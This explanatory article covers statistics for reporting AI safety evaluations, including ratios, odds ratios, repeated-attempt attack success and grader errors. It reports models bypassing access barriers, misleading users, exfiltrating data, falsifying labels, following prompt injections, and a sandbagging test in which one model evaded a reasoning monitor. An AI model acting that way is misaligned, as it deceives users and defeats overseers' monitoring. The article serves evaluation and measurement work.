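In another test from the same card, OpenAI checked whether models look for a way around barriers such as an access-denied error. Sol did so in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%, a ratio of 3.4. The rates show that Astra does this much less often than Sol but still does it in almost one run in five. The ratio alone would not show how often Astra does it.

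In the card's appendix, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate exceeds GPT-6 Sol's by "nearly 8x" in the coding test and "nearly 16x" in the search test. The coding multiple can be compared with Astra's multiple of 4, to conclude that GPT-6 Sol misleads users half as often as Astra, only if GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was the same in both comparisons. OpenAI had slightly updated the tests in between, so that rate may have changed. In an updated version of the test of blocked commands, for instance, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate was 7.3% instead of 5%. The text gives no rate for either version of the coding test.

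Medical studies often leave out absolute risks too. *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation of Absolute Risk* (Alonso-Coello, Carrasco-Labra and colleagues, 2013) cites an analysis of leading general medical journals in which 68% of the studies left absolute risks out of the abstract. About half of those studies didn't report them elsewhere in the article.

### The DeepSeek evaluation

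Summaries of a report can quote a multiple without the underlying rates, as happened with a US government comparison from September 2025. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek against four American models. Some tests measured agent hijacking, in which an attacker's instructions divert an agent from the user's task. According to NIST's press release, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, an agent running on the most secure DeepSeek model was, on average, "12 times more likely" to obey such instructions than one running on a US frontier model. The release doesn't give the rates, and Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) repeated the multiple without them.

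The release does give rates for jailbreaking, which is writing a prompt to get a model to answer requests it should refuse. With a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. The ratio is again about 12, but a reader can also see from the rates that the DeepSeek model had almost no resistance to the technique. A reader could not tell from the hijacking figure alone whether the rates behind it were similar to these or closer to 1.2% and 0.1%.

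CAISI's full report does contain rates for individual hijacking attacks. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's R1 tried to steal two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for US models, a ratio of about 9. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that, in another set of tests, DeepSeek V3.1 produced phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts and the leading US model in none, so no ratio can be calculated. Attackers succeeded against DeepSeek's agents in a third to a half of attempts in these tests, so the multiple did not exaggerate a tiny risk. Including these rates would have made the release more informative and no less critical of DeepSeek.

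"On average" is also ambiguous, because it could mean averaging the ratios or averaging the rates before taking their ratio. Suppose one attack succeeds 40% of the time against one model and 4% against another, and a second attack succeeds 30% and 1% of the time. The ratios are 10 and 30, which average 20. The average rates are 35% and 2.5%, which give a ratio of 14. The release does not specify which method produced the 12.

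An average can also hide differences between groups of users. NIST states that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models did. Ticong reports that, on one dataset, DeepSeek's V3.1 echoed such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for US models. V3.1 therefore echoed them about twice as often as the US models in English, and four to six times as often in Chinese.

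### The case for ratios

Despite these problems, medical statisticians usually prefer ratios for combining the results of several studies. Deeks and colleagues advise against combining risk differences in most cases because evidence suggests that ratios are, on average, more consistent across studies. Alonso-Coello and colleagues point out that baseline risks vary because studies differ in how sick their patients are and how long researchers follow them, and that risk differences vary with baseline risk. However, *Empirical comparisons of heterogeneity magnitudes of the risk difference, relative risk* (Zhao, Slate and colleagues, 2022) points out that the usual statistical tests are expected to find inconsistency more often in risk differences than in odds ratios, which could make risk differences look less consistent than they are.

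If a ratio is stable, people can apply it to their own baseline. Suppose Astra causes 53% fewer serious failures than Sol in every setting. A team with a baseline of 2 failures per 10,000 tasks would avoid about 1 by switching, while a team with riskier work and a baseline of 100 would avoid about 53. The average difference in OpenAI's test, 7 per 10,000, would be wrong for both teams.

OpenAI's results give mixed support for this. A model's reasoning sometimes includes the possibility that it is in a test, and the model may behave better as a result. When OpenAI kept only the coding tasks in which neither model showed signs of this, Astra had 57% fewer severity-3 flags than Sol, close to the 53% for all tasks. A similar restriction changed the reduction for GPT-6 Sol only from 36% to 37%.

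The written approval policy in the workplace tests had a much less stable effect. It cut GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate by 57%. The same ratio would have cut Astra's rate from 3.4% to about 1.4%, but Astra's rate fell only to 3.0%. Subtracting Sol's drop of 10.8 percentage points from Astra's rate gives an even worse prediction of −7.4%. Ratios can also predict impossible rates. If one model fails 10% of the time, a model 12 times as likely to fail would have to fail 120% of the time. A later section discusses whether ratios from tests hold in real use.

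Even if a ratio is stable, readers need the baseline rate to weigh it against a cost. Higgins and colleagues recommend absolute measures for trade-offs between benefits and harms, and the same applies to money. If Astra cost 5 cents more per task than Sol, a company would pay about $70 for each flag it avoided at the published rates. If both rates were a hundred times lower, Astra would still have 53% fewer flags, but avoiding one would cost about $7,000. A company might pay $70 to keep an agent from deleting its data but decide that $7,000 is too much.

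## Odds ratios and why they are mistaken for relative risks

The odds of a failure are the number of failures divided by the number of non-failures. A configuration that fails in 20 of 100 runs has a failure rate of 20% but odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. The odds ratio divides one configuration's odds by the other's. If the two failure rates are p₁ and p₀:

odds ratio = [p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀)]

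Rearranging the terms gives:

odds ratio = (p₁ ÷ p₀) × [(1 − p₀) ÷ (1 − p₁)]

The odds ratio is the relative risk multiplied by a second factor, which compares how often the two configurations avoid failure. This factor is close to 1 when both rarely fail. In the comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on 54,218 coding tasks, both models avoided a severity-3 flag more than 99.8% of the time, so the second factor is 1.0007. Sol's relative risk compared with Astra is 2.147 and its odds ratio is 2.149, so confusing the two would do no harm here.

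In OpenAI's test of whether models respect warnings, Sol looked for a way around a barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%, so the relative risk is 3.4. Sol's odds are 0.64 ÷ 0.36 = 1.78 and Astra's are 0.19 ÷ 0.81 = 0.235, so the odds ratio is 7.6. Someone who mistook the odds ratio for a relative risk would think Sol was 7.6 times as likely as Astra to do this, but that is impossible because 7.6 × 19% is 144%.

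In another of OpenAI's tests, each model had a browsing task and access to a simulated message board containing instructions to misbehave, supposedly left by other agents. Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and Astra in 27%. The table compares this result with three others from the same card.

| Outcome | Sol | Astra | Relative risk | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity-3 flag in coding | 0.135% | 0.063% | 2.1 | 2.1 |
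| Data exfiltration in workplace tests | 14.1% | 4.3% | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Working around a barrier | 64% | 19% | 3.4 | 7.6 |
| Engaging with the message board | 84% | 27% | 3.1 | 14.2 |

The last three relative risks are nearly the same, but the odds ratio almost quadruples as the failure rates rise. Whenever the two rates differ, the odds ratio is further from 1 than the relative risk, so reading it as a relative risk always exaggerates the change. The exaggeration is at most about 11% if both rates are below 10%, but it can be larger if only one rate is low. In Apollo Research's test, Astra falsified labels in 0.17% of runs and Sol in 36%, so the relative risk is 212 and the odds ratio is 330.

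### Why statisticians use odds ratios

One reason people use odds ratios is that the odds change by the same factor whether they count failures or successes. In OpenAI's prompt injection test, failures fell by a factor of 18 with Astra, while successes rose by 3.7%. The odds of a failure fell by a factor of 18.6, and the odds of a success rose by the same factor. Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2024) note in *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* that people usually consider this symmetry an advantage over the relative risk.

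Odds ratios also work when nobody knows the failure rate. Suppose a developer collects 200 serious incidents and, for comparison, a random sample of 1,000 tasks that went well. A system prompt urging persistence was present in 80 of the incidents and 200 of the other tasks. The developer can't calculate a failure rate, because the sample contains all the failures but only a small fraction of the successes. But the odds ratio is (80 ÷ 120) ÷ (200 ÷ 800) = 2.7, which, apart from chance, is what the developer would get by checking every task. Medical researchers call this design a case-control study. When failures are rare, the odds ratio is also a good estimate of the relative risk.

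The most common reason is that odds ratios come out of logistic regression, the standard method for estimating how several factors affect a yes-or-no outcome. It works with the natural logarithm of the odds, or log-odds:

log-odds of failure = b + c₁ + c₂ + …

Here b is a starting value, and each c is the effect of one factor, such as a new model or a longer system prompt. Adding c to the log-odds multiplies the odds by eᶜ, so eᶜ is the odds ratio for that factor. For example, a c of 0.69 roughly doubles the odds.

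A rate has to stay between 0 and 100%, but log-odds can take any value, so a model of the log-odds never predicts an impossible rate. For example, an odds ratio of 12 raises a failure rate of 10% to 57%, while a relative risk of 12 would raise it to an impossible 120%.

### Non-collapsibility

An odds ratio can be the same in every group of prompts but different when the groups are combined. Suppose a developer runs two configurations on a test in which half the prompts are easy and half are hard.

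| Prompts | Configuration A | Configuration B | Difference | Relative risk | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 10% | 50% | 40 points | 5 | 9 |
| Hard half | 50% | 90% | 40 points | 1.8 | 9 |
| All | 30% | 70% | 40 points | 2.3 | 5.4 |

In the easy half, the odds rise from 1/9 to 1, and in the hard half from 1 to 9, so the odds ratio is 9 in each. Over the whole test, the odds rise from 3/7 to 7/3, an odds ratio of only 5.4, which is lower than in either half. Statisticians call this non-collapsibility. The overall relative risk of 2.3 lies between the relative risks for the two halves, as an average should.

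This result occurs because odds rise faster and faster as a rate approaches 100%, so the odds calculated from an average rate differ from the average of the odds. It doesn't come from a flaw in the test, such as one configuration getting harder prompts, since both configurations faced the same ones.

This makes odds ratios from different reports hard to compare. From the same data, a developer who pools all the prompts would report 5.4, and one whose regression accounts for difficulty would report 9. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2021) warn in *Effect size reporting among prominent health journals* that odds ratios aren't comparable across studies with different data and models for this reason. The problem nearly disappears when failures are rare in every group, because the odds ratio is then close to the relative risk.

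### The heart-referral study

The best-known misreading of an odds ratio began with a 1999 study by Schulman, Berlin and colleagues, *The Effect of Race and Sex on Physicians’ Recommendations for Cardiac Catheterization*. They hired actors to play patients with chest pain, using the same scripts and identical gowns, and showed each of 720 doctors one recorded interview. The doctors decided whether to refer the patient for cardiac catheterisation, a test in which a doctor threads a thin tube into the heart.

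Physicians in the study by Schulman and colleagues referred 90.6% of white patients and 84.7% of black patients. The figures for men and women were also 90.6% and 84.7%, respectively. The relative risk of referral is therefore 0.93 in both comparisons, but the study used logistic regression and reported odds ratios of 0.6.

Journalists mistook the odds ratio of 0.6 for a relative risk. According to PR News' *Media needs better clarification of controversial medical research*, the media reported that black people and women were "40 percent less likely" to be referred. A trade newsletter's article, *Race and sex influence catheterization referral* (1999), made a larger mistake with the odds ratio of 0.4 for black women compared with white men. It said that black women "received just 40% of the referrals" of white men, when the true figure was about 86%.

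Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch published a correction in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had also published the study. Dartmouth Medical School's *Dartmouth Researchers Urge Caution in Communicating Results to Public* (1999) summarises their three objections. The odds ratio exaggerated the difference in referral rates, because most patients in every group were referred. The study compared all black patients with all white patients and all women with all men, although doctors referred 91% of white men, white women and black men alike, and 78% of black women. It also assumed that catheterisation was always the best care.

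Schwartz and colleagues put most of the blame on the researchers and the journal, because the media "simply reported what they were told". California Healthline's *MINORITY HEALTH* reports that Schulman and colleagues conceded that odds ratios had probably caused confusion. It also reports that other critics stated the result more clearly, saying that doctors referred nine out of ten white men, black men and white women, and eight out of ten black women.

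The relative risk of 0.93 can also mislead, by making the gap look trivial. Doctors did not refer 15.3% of black patients, compared with 9.4% of white patients, so black patients were 1.6 times as likely to go without a referral. This ratio is more relevant if the harm is missing out on the test, and it uses the less common outcome, as the Cochrane handbook suggests. A newspaper could have accurately written that black patients were "63% more likely to be turned down", or that about 6 more black patients in every 100 went without a referral. The second version avoids having to choose between the two ratios.

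Researchers make the same mistake. Chu and colleagues sampled 400 articles that used odds ratios, from four prominent journals between 2010 and 2019. Only 94 described the size of an effect in words, and 54 of those (57%) did so incorrectly, mostly by treating the odds ratio as a relative risk. One article reported that households that had attended a seminar on chickens were "8.3 times more likely" to know about a vaccine. Since 78.2% of the other households also knew about it, the relative risk was only 1.24.

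The 57% includes some harmless errors, because Chu and colleagues judged the wording, not the size of the error. For example, they counted it as incorrect when an article described an odds ratio of 0.47 as a "53% reduction in the risk" of heart disease. Astra's odds ratio compared with Sol is also 0.47, and "53% fewer flags" is correct because flags are so rare that the relative risk is the same.

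### Do odds ratios travel better?

Some statisticians prefer the odds ratio despite the confusion. Doi, Furuya-Kanamori and colleagues (2020), in *Questionable utility of the relative risk in clinical research*, urge medical researchers to use it instead of the relative risk. They argue that the odds ratio is "portable", meaning that it stays the same in populations with different baseline risks. The relative risk can't always stay the same, because no risk can exceed 100%. A treatment can multiply a risk of 10% by up to 10, but a risk of 50% by no more than 2. Relative risks above 1 must therefore eventually shrink as the outcome becomes more common, even if the treatment works in the same way.

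Doi and colleagues also analysed 140,620 trials from the Cochrane database of medical reviews and found no association between the odds ratio and how common the outcome was, but they pooled trials of unrelated treatments. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Is OR “portable” in meta-analysis?*, looked within 40,243 separate meta-analyses, each combining trials that address one question. In nearly half of them, the correlation between odds ratio and baseline risk was above 0.5 or below −0.5. Usually the odds ratio was higher where the baseline risk was lower.

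That result probably overstates the problem. Some of these meta-analyses had only three trials, and a correlation that strong would then occur by chance a third of the time. Random variation also biases the correlation in the reported direction, because a trial whose control group happens to have unusually many bad outcomes will show a higher baseline risk and a lower odds ratio.

The objection to the mathematical argument is stronger. Xiao, Chu and colleagues (2021), in *Odds Ratios are far from "portable"*, call the argument circular because Doi and colleagues assume a constant odds ratio and then show that the relative risk varies. One could instead assume a constant relative risk, as long as no risk exceeds 100%, and show that the odds ratio varies. In trials of blood pressure drugs cited by Colnet and colleagues, treatment cut the risk of stroke by 40% both in patients with a baseline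 risk of 1.5% and in those with a baseline risk of 20%, but the odds ratio was 0.60 in the first group and 0.55 in the second. Xiao and colleagues conclude that neither ratio is portable everywhere.

In their reply, *The Odds Ratio is "portable" across baseline risk* (2022), Doi and colleagues say that misinterpreting the odds ratio is a trivial issue compared with the relative risk's lack of portability, and that non-collapsibility is not a bias. The debate continues in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), on how non-collapsibility distorts meta-analyses, which calls switching to the relative risk "a reasonable strategy" but repeats the point about the relative risk's ceiling.

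OpenAI's workplace tests don't favour either measure. Applying the relative risk for the written approval policy from Sol's results to Astra gives a predicted failure rate of 1.4%, and using the odds ratio gives 1.3%. Both are far below the actual rate of 3.0%. At rates this low, the two measures give nearly the same prediction.

The two sides do agree that readers should see risks. Doi and colleagues want researchers to convert odds ratios into risks before interpreting them, and Xiao and colleagues want researchers to report the baseline risk with every effect.

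### Log-odds in AI evaluation

AI evaluators use hierarchical logistic models because their data have several levels. A test may include several runs of each task, several tasks in each environment and several models. A hierarchical model allows for variation at each level, so when a task has only a few runs, the model can estimate its failure rate partly from similar tasks. The UK AI Security Institute's HiBayES software fits models of this kind.

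*Propensity Inference* (2026) used HiBayES to study how 12 factors affect whether a model takes an action that nobody authorised. Its formula is the logistic regression above, with a separate starting value for each pairing of a model and an environment. The results are therefore odds ratios within a pairing, like the nines in the earlier example, and will tend to be further from 1 than an odds ratio for all the runs together. (It also uses "odds ratio" for the odds under a single set of conditions, which could confuse readers.)

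*Propensity Inference* treats increases from 1% to 2%, 5% to 10%, 33% to 50% and 96% to 98% as approximately equal, because each roughly doubles the odds, and presents this as desirable. This is reasonable for studying what influences a model's behaviour, since a factor might have the same underlying effect on a model that rarely misbehaves and one that often does. But it is a poor guide to harm, because over 10,000 runs the four increases would add 100, 500, 1,700 and 200 failures respectively.

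#### Converting back to rates

A reader who has an odds ratio and the baseline rate p₀ can calculate the other rate with a formula that Doi and colleagues give:

p₁ = (odds ratio × p₀) ÷ (1 − p₀ + odds ratio × p₀)

Applying an odds ratio of 7.6 to Astra's 19% gives Sol's 64%. The same odds ratio would turn 1% into 7%, or 90% into 98.6%, so it means little without a baseline.

The formula gives the wrong answer if the odds ratio comes from within groups and the baseline is an overall average. In the example with easy and hard prompts, applying the odds ratio of 9 to configuration A's overall rate of 30% gives 79% for configuration B, but B's actual rate is 70%.

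Evaluators who have the fitted model can avoid this error by converting first and averaging afterwards. For each task, they add up the log-odds under each configuration and convert the sum into a rate:

rate = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−log-odds))

For the easy prompts, configuration A's log-odds are −2.2, which corresponds to a rate of 10%. Configuration B adds 2.2 (the logarithm of 9), which brings the log-odds to 0 and the rate to 50%. The same steps give 50% for A and 90% for B on the hard prompts. Averaging the easy and hard rates gives 30% for A and 70% for B, which the evaluator can subtract to get the absolute difference or divide to get the relative risk. To get an interval, the evaluator repeats the calculation for each of the many plausible sets of values that a Bayesian model produces, and reports the range of the middle 95% of the results.

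*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) converted its main results in this way. It compared novices who had help from a language model with novices who had only the internet. The researchers used a hierarchical model that allowed for differences in skill to predict the outcome for each participant and task, then calculated relative risks from those predictions. They used odds ratios only in a separate analysis of how far participants got in each procedure.

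The evaluator also has to decide which tasks to average over. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) compares hierarchical models with plain averages for measuring benchmark accuracy. Its publisher, NIST, notes that evaluators often don't specify whether they mean accuracy on the benchmark's own questions or on the wider range of questions it represents. The same ambiguity affects failure rates.

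Averaging log-odds across tasks and then converting the average to a failure rate can badly understate rare failures. Suppose a model fails on 0.01% of runs in nine tenths of its tasks and on 5% in the remaining tenth. Its average failure rate is 0.51%. Converting the average log-odds gives 0.019%, which is 27 times too low, because averaging on a log scale gives little weight to the few tasks where nearly all the failures happen.

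## Repeated attempts and grading errors

Every measure so far is calculated from two failure rates. Those rates depend on how many attempts an attacker gets and which grader judges the outputs, both of which testers decide before they compare anything. Either decision can change all five measures even when the models stay the same.

### The number of attempts

An attacker whose first attempt fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability of at least one success is therefore:

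success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The attack success rate is the share of an attacker's goals that are met within a stated number of attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is misleading because it suggests the share of attacks that succeed. The table applies the formula to two models with success rates of 2% and 0.2% per attempt.

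| Attempts | Weaker model | Stronger model | Difference in points | Relative risk | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 0.2% | 1.8 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 18.3% | 2.0% | 16.3 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 86.7% | 18.1% | 69 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 86.5% | 13.5 | 0.86 | almost 0 |

A developer could accurately report that the stronger model cuts successful attacks by 90%, or by 14%, depending on the number of attempts. At first, both models' attack success rates grow roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so the relative risk barely changes. Then the weaker model's rate levels off near 100% while the stronger model's rate keeps rising. With enough attempts, the relative risk approaches 1, unless one of the models never fails. The absolute difference peaks at about 70 percentage points, after 127 attempts, and then shrinks.

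The odds ratio moves away from 1 instead, because the stronger model resists all 1,000 attempts 13.5% of the time, while the weaker one does so only about twice in a billion.

The right number of attempts to assume depends on the attacker. A planted instruction that an agent reads once gets one attempt, while someone who can automate requests may get thousands. Real attempts are rarely independent. An attacker who learns from failures will succeed more often than the formula predicts, but each failure gives the developer another chance to notice and block the attacker.

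### The Gray Swan results

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, ran 1,810 prompt injection attacks against GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports an estimated success rate within 15 attempts per scenario of 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. Compared with Sol, Astra has a relative risk of 0.31 and an odds ratio of 0.25. The difference is 18.5 percentage points, or one extra success against Sol for every 5.4 scenarios. Astra ran with safeguards enabled. OpenAI doesn't say in its description whether Sol did too, so safeguards may explain part of the gap.

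If all scenarios were equally difficult, we could use the formula to calculate per-attempt rates from the rates over 15 attempts. Sol's 27.0% would correspond to 2.1% per attempt and Astra's 8.5% to 0.59%, for a relative risk of 0.28. This is close to the relative risk of 0.31 for the overall rates, because 15 attempts are too few to bring either rate near 100%.

However, the scenarios vary in difficulty, and results from an earlier set of 1,130 Gray Swan attacks show how much this matters. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 gives success rates for both one attempt and 15.

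| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts | Formula's prediction for 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |

The formula overestimates all three rates, Sol's the most. A single attempt was roughly 15 times as likely to succeed against Sol as against Opus 5, but at least one success in 15 attempts was 10 times as likely. The absolute difference grew from 2.9 percentage points for one attempt to 18 for 15 attempts.

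Sol's rate within 15 attempts was 20.0% on this set and 27.0% on the larger one, so comparing Opus 5's 2.0% with Astra's 8.5% would be misleading. Gray Swan reported that 8,648 of more than 272,000 attempts succeeded in an earlier competition, with rates from 0.5% for the most robust model to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini's 8.5% isn't comparable with Astra's either, because it is a rate per attempt and Astra's is a rate within 15 attempts.

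#### Scenarios of unequal difficulty

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains why the formula fails for averages. The paper derives the formula for a single prompt and confirms that it fits the data for each prompt. The average over many prompts rises more slowly because the easy prompts soon succeed and the remaining ones have very low success rates.

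An extreme case reproduces Sol's results. Suppose attacks succeed 14% of the time in 22% of the scenarios and never in the rest. The average success rate for one attempt is then 3.1%. After 15 attempts, the attacker has succeeded in about 90% of the vulnerable scenarios, or about 20% of all scenarios. Further attempts cannot raise the rate above 22%, although the formula gives nearly 100% after a few hundred.

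The formula's error grows with the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that prompt injections against an older model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The formula, applied to the 4.7% rate, predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100.

Anthropic's computer-use test shows how concentrated the successes can be. An automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios. It succeeded in 0.54% of attempts against Opus 5 with extended reasoning, all in the same scenario. If the scenarios had been equally difficult, it would have succeeded at least once in about nine of the 14.

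Unequal difficulty can change which configuration looks safer. In the same test, Claude Opus 4.8 gave in to 7.14% of attempts with extended reasoning and 6.21% without it, but the attacker succeeded at least once in 7 scenarios with extended reasoning and in 9 without it. With only 14 scenarios, this reversal could be chance. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much clearer reversal between two attack methods against one model. The method with the lower success rate on the first attempt was ahead by the 15th, and after 1,000 attempts it led by 92.6% to 75.2%.

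#### Predicting the rate for more attempts

Feng and colleagues also offer a better way to extrapolate. They describe the spread of success rates across prompts with a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 that has two parameters, α and β. For large k, this gives:

success within k attempts ≈ 1 − C × k^(−α)

C is a constant that depends on α and β. A small α means many prompts have success rates close to zero. If α is 0.4, doubling the number of attempts cuts the share of unmet goals by only 24%. Under the simple formula, doubling the attempts squares that share, so 10% unmet would become 1%.

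Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts on each of 159 prompts to predict the success rate within 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.7 points. Applying the simple formula to each prompt's observed rate and averaging the results gave an average error of 12 points. These predictions were too low because the formula gives a prompt with no successes in 100 attempts no chance of ever succeeding. Evaluators who rely on each prompt's observed rate therefore tend to underestimate the risk from many attempts, while those who have only the average rate per attempt tend to overestimate it.

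### The best of 392 against a single sample

Some published comparisons allow one method more attempts than the other. In one that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, a new attack method had a success rate of 0.89 against a Llama 2 model, and an existing method had a rate of 0.31. For the new method, the original researchers generated 392 responses to each prompt (8 at each of 49 settings), used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, and counted a success if the judge considered it harmful. For the existing method, they generated one response per prompt.

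A prompt with a 1% chance of success per sample has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 samples. The relative risk of 2.9 and the difference of 58 points therefore combine the effect of the method with the effect of 391 more chances. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another. They suggest giving the existing method 392 chances as well.

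They also ran a similar experiment with 49 samples per prompt at each setting. The success rate for one sample stayed near 0.2 at almost every setting, but the rate for the best of 49 varied widely. Some settings lowered the chance of success on many prompts while raising it from almost zero to a little above zero on others. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average for one sample, but the small increases made a large difference over 49 samples.

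Another study in their review scored 17 attack methods on the best of about 50 attempts, but allowed only one attempt for the baseline of unaltered prompts. For one model, the baseline success rate was 0.31, but it rose to 0.83 when Chouldechova and colleagues allowed 50 attempts there too. The best of the 17 methods had scored 0.88, though with a different judge.

Unequal numbers of attempts don't undermine a finding that one model is safer if that model faced more attempts. Anthropic points out that attacks succeeded more often against Sol with one attempt (3.1%) than against Opus 5 with 15 (2.0%). Giving Sol's attacker 15 attempts could only widen the gap.

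### How grading errors change each measure

A grader's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that it flags, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of acceptable outputs that it flags by mistake. If the real failure rate is p, flags come from both groups:

measured rate = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × p

When the grader makes errors at the same rates for both configurations, subtracting one measured rate from the other removes the first FPR:

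measured difference = (TPR − FPR) × real difference

Grading errors shrink the absolute difference by the same factor whether failures are common or rare. Their effect on the relative risk depends on the baseline failure rate, because the FPR doesn't cancel when one measured failure rate is divided by the other. The table shows the results for common and rare failures with a grader that has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%.

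| | Common: real | Common: measured | Rare: real | Rare: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model's failure rate | 40% | 36.6% | 0.1% | 1.09% |
| New model's failure rate | 4% | 4.6% | 0.01% | 1.01% |
| Difference in points | 36 | 32 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Relative risk | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.93 |
| Odds ratio | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.93 |
| Number needed to harm | 2.8 | 3.1 | 1,111 | 1,248 |

When failures are rare, nearly all the flags are false positives, and both models have about the same number of them. A real 90% reduction in failures then looks like a 7% reduction, while the measured absolute difference is only 11% too small. If the grader instead never flags an acceptable output but misses half of each model's real failures, the measured absolute difference is half the true one, but the relative risk is correct.

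Expected counts can be badly wrong even when the difference between them is nearly right. In the rare case, the new model would have 100 real failures over a million tasks but about 10,090 flags. The two models would differ by 900 real failures, and the measured difference would be 801.

False positives also build up over repeated attempts. If the FPR is 1% and errors are independent, a model that never fails has a 14% chance of appearing to fail at least once in 15 attempts, and a 98% chance in 392 attempts.

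#### Errors that differ between models

A grader can make equally safe configurations appear to differ if its error rates differ between them. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each have a true failure rate of 50%, and a grader that is about 80% accurate on both. The measured failure rates are 0.60 and 0.46. The grader must therefore catch 90% of the first system's failures and wrongly flag 30% of its acceptable outputs, compared with 76% and 16% for the second. This produces a measured difference of 14 percentage points, a relative risk of 1.3 and an odds ratio of 1.8, although the systems are equally safe. Equal overall accuracy doesn't prevent this bias, because the proportions of missed failures and false alarms can still differ between systems.

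In a study cited by Chouldechova and colleagues, two graders often misclassified one Claude model's particular way of responding safely as harmful, but rarely made this error with other models. In the same study, a rule-based grader put the attack success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT grader reversed the ranking, with rates of 64% and 36%.

People have to agree on what counts as a failure before they can measure a grader's errors. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten prompts that another study had used to test for banned political activities. They judged that answering would clearly violate the policy for only one prompt, would be borderline for seven, and would clearly be allowed for two.

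### The monitor in the Astra comparison

In the comparison on 54,218 coding tasks, the monitor gave Sol 73 severity-3 flags and Astra 34, based on their written reasoning, or chain of thought. According to OpenAI, Astra's chain of thought is usually shorter than Sol's, is more often empty or nearly empty, and often omits or weakens the evidence that a monitor needs. The monitor may therefore have caught a smaller share of Astra's failures than of Sol's.

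If there were no false positives, the number of real failures would be the number of flags divided by the TPR, so:

real relative risk = (34 ÷ 73) × (TPR for Sol ÷ TPR for Astra)

| Astra's TPR as a share of Sol's | Astra's real failures compared with Sol's |
|---|---|
| 100% | 53% fewer |
| 80% | 42% fewer |
| 60% | 22% fewer |
| 47% | about the same |
| 40% | 16% more |

The 53% reduction would disappear if the monitor caught Astra's failures only 47% as often as Sol's. For example, if it caught 90% of Sol's failures and 42% of Astra's, each model would have had about 81 actual failures.

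False positives would have the opposite effect. If 20 of each model's flags were mistaken, the monitor would have caught 53 real failures by Sol and 14 by Astra, a reduction of 74%. Astra's TPR would then have to fall to 26% of Sol's for the improvement to disappear.

OpenAI gives no TPR for either model on these tasks, but its other tests provide some indirect evidence. Monitors that saw only the models' actions did better with Astra than with Sol, while monitors that saw only the reasoning, or everything, generally did worse with Astra. Many severity-3 failures, such as deleting cloud data, leave a visible command. In another test, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a planted target, and a monitor that saw everything caught every successful attack.

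The monitor caught much less of Astra's misbehaviour when it left no such trace. In a test of dangerous knowledge, OpenAI told both models to give wrong answers on purpose and to avoid detection. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. That is far below the 47% threshold, but Astra was not told to hide what it was doing in the coding simulation. Most of the severity-3 examples that OpenAI describes involve visible actions, so a fall in detection to 47% seems unlikely. A fall to 80% is more plausible and would reduce the improvement to 42%.

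### Correcting for the grader

An evaluator who knows both error rates can rearrange the earlier formula to recover the real failure rate:

real rate = (measured rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

For the two equally safe systems, this gives (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ 0.60 and (0.46 − 0.16) ÷ 0.60, both 0.5. The correction requires separate error rates for each system, which Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that evaluators report.

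Estimating the TPR is hard when failures are rare, because someone has to find the failures that the grader missed. If the monitor missed as many of Astra's failures as it caught, the 54,184 unflagged tasks would include 34 failures, or about 1 in 1,600. A person who read a random 1,000 of those tasks would probably find one failure or none. Evaluators can instead plant known failures and count how many the grader catches, but the result applies only to failures like the planted ones.

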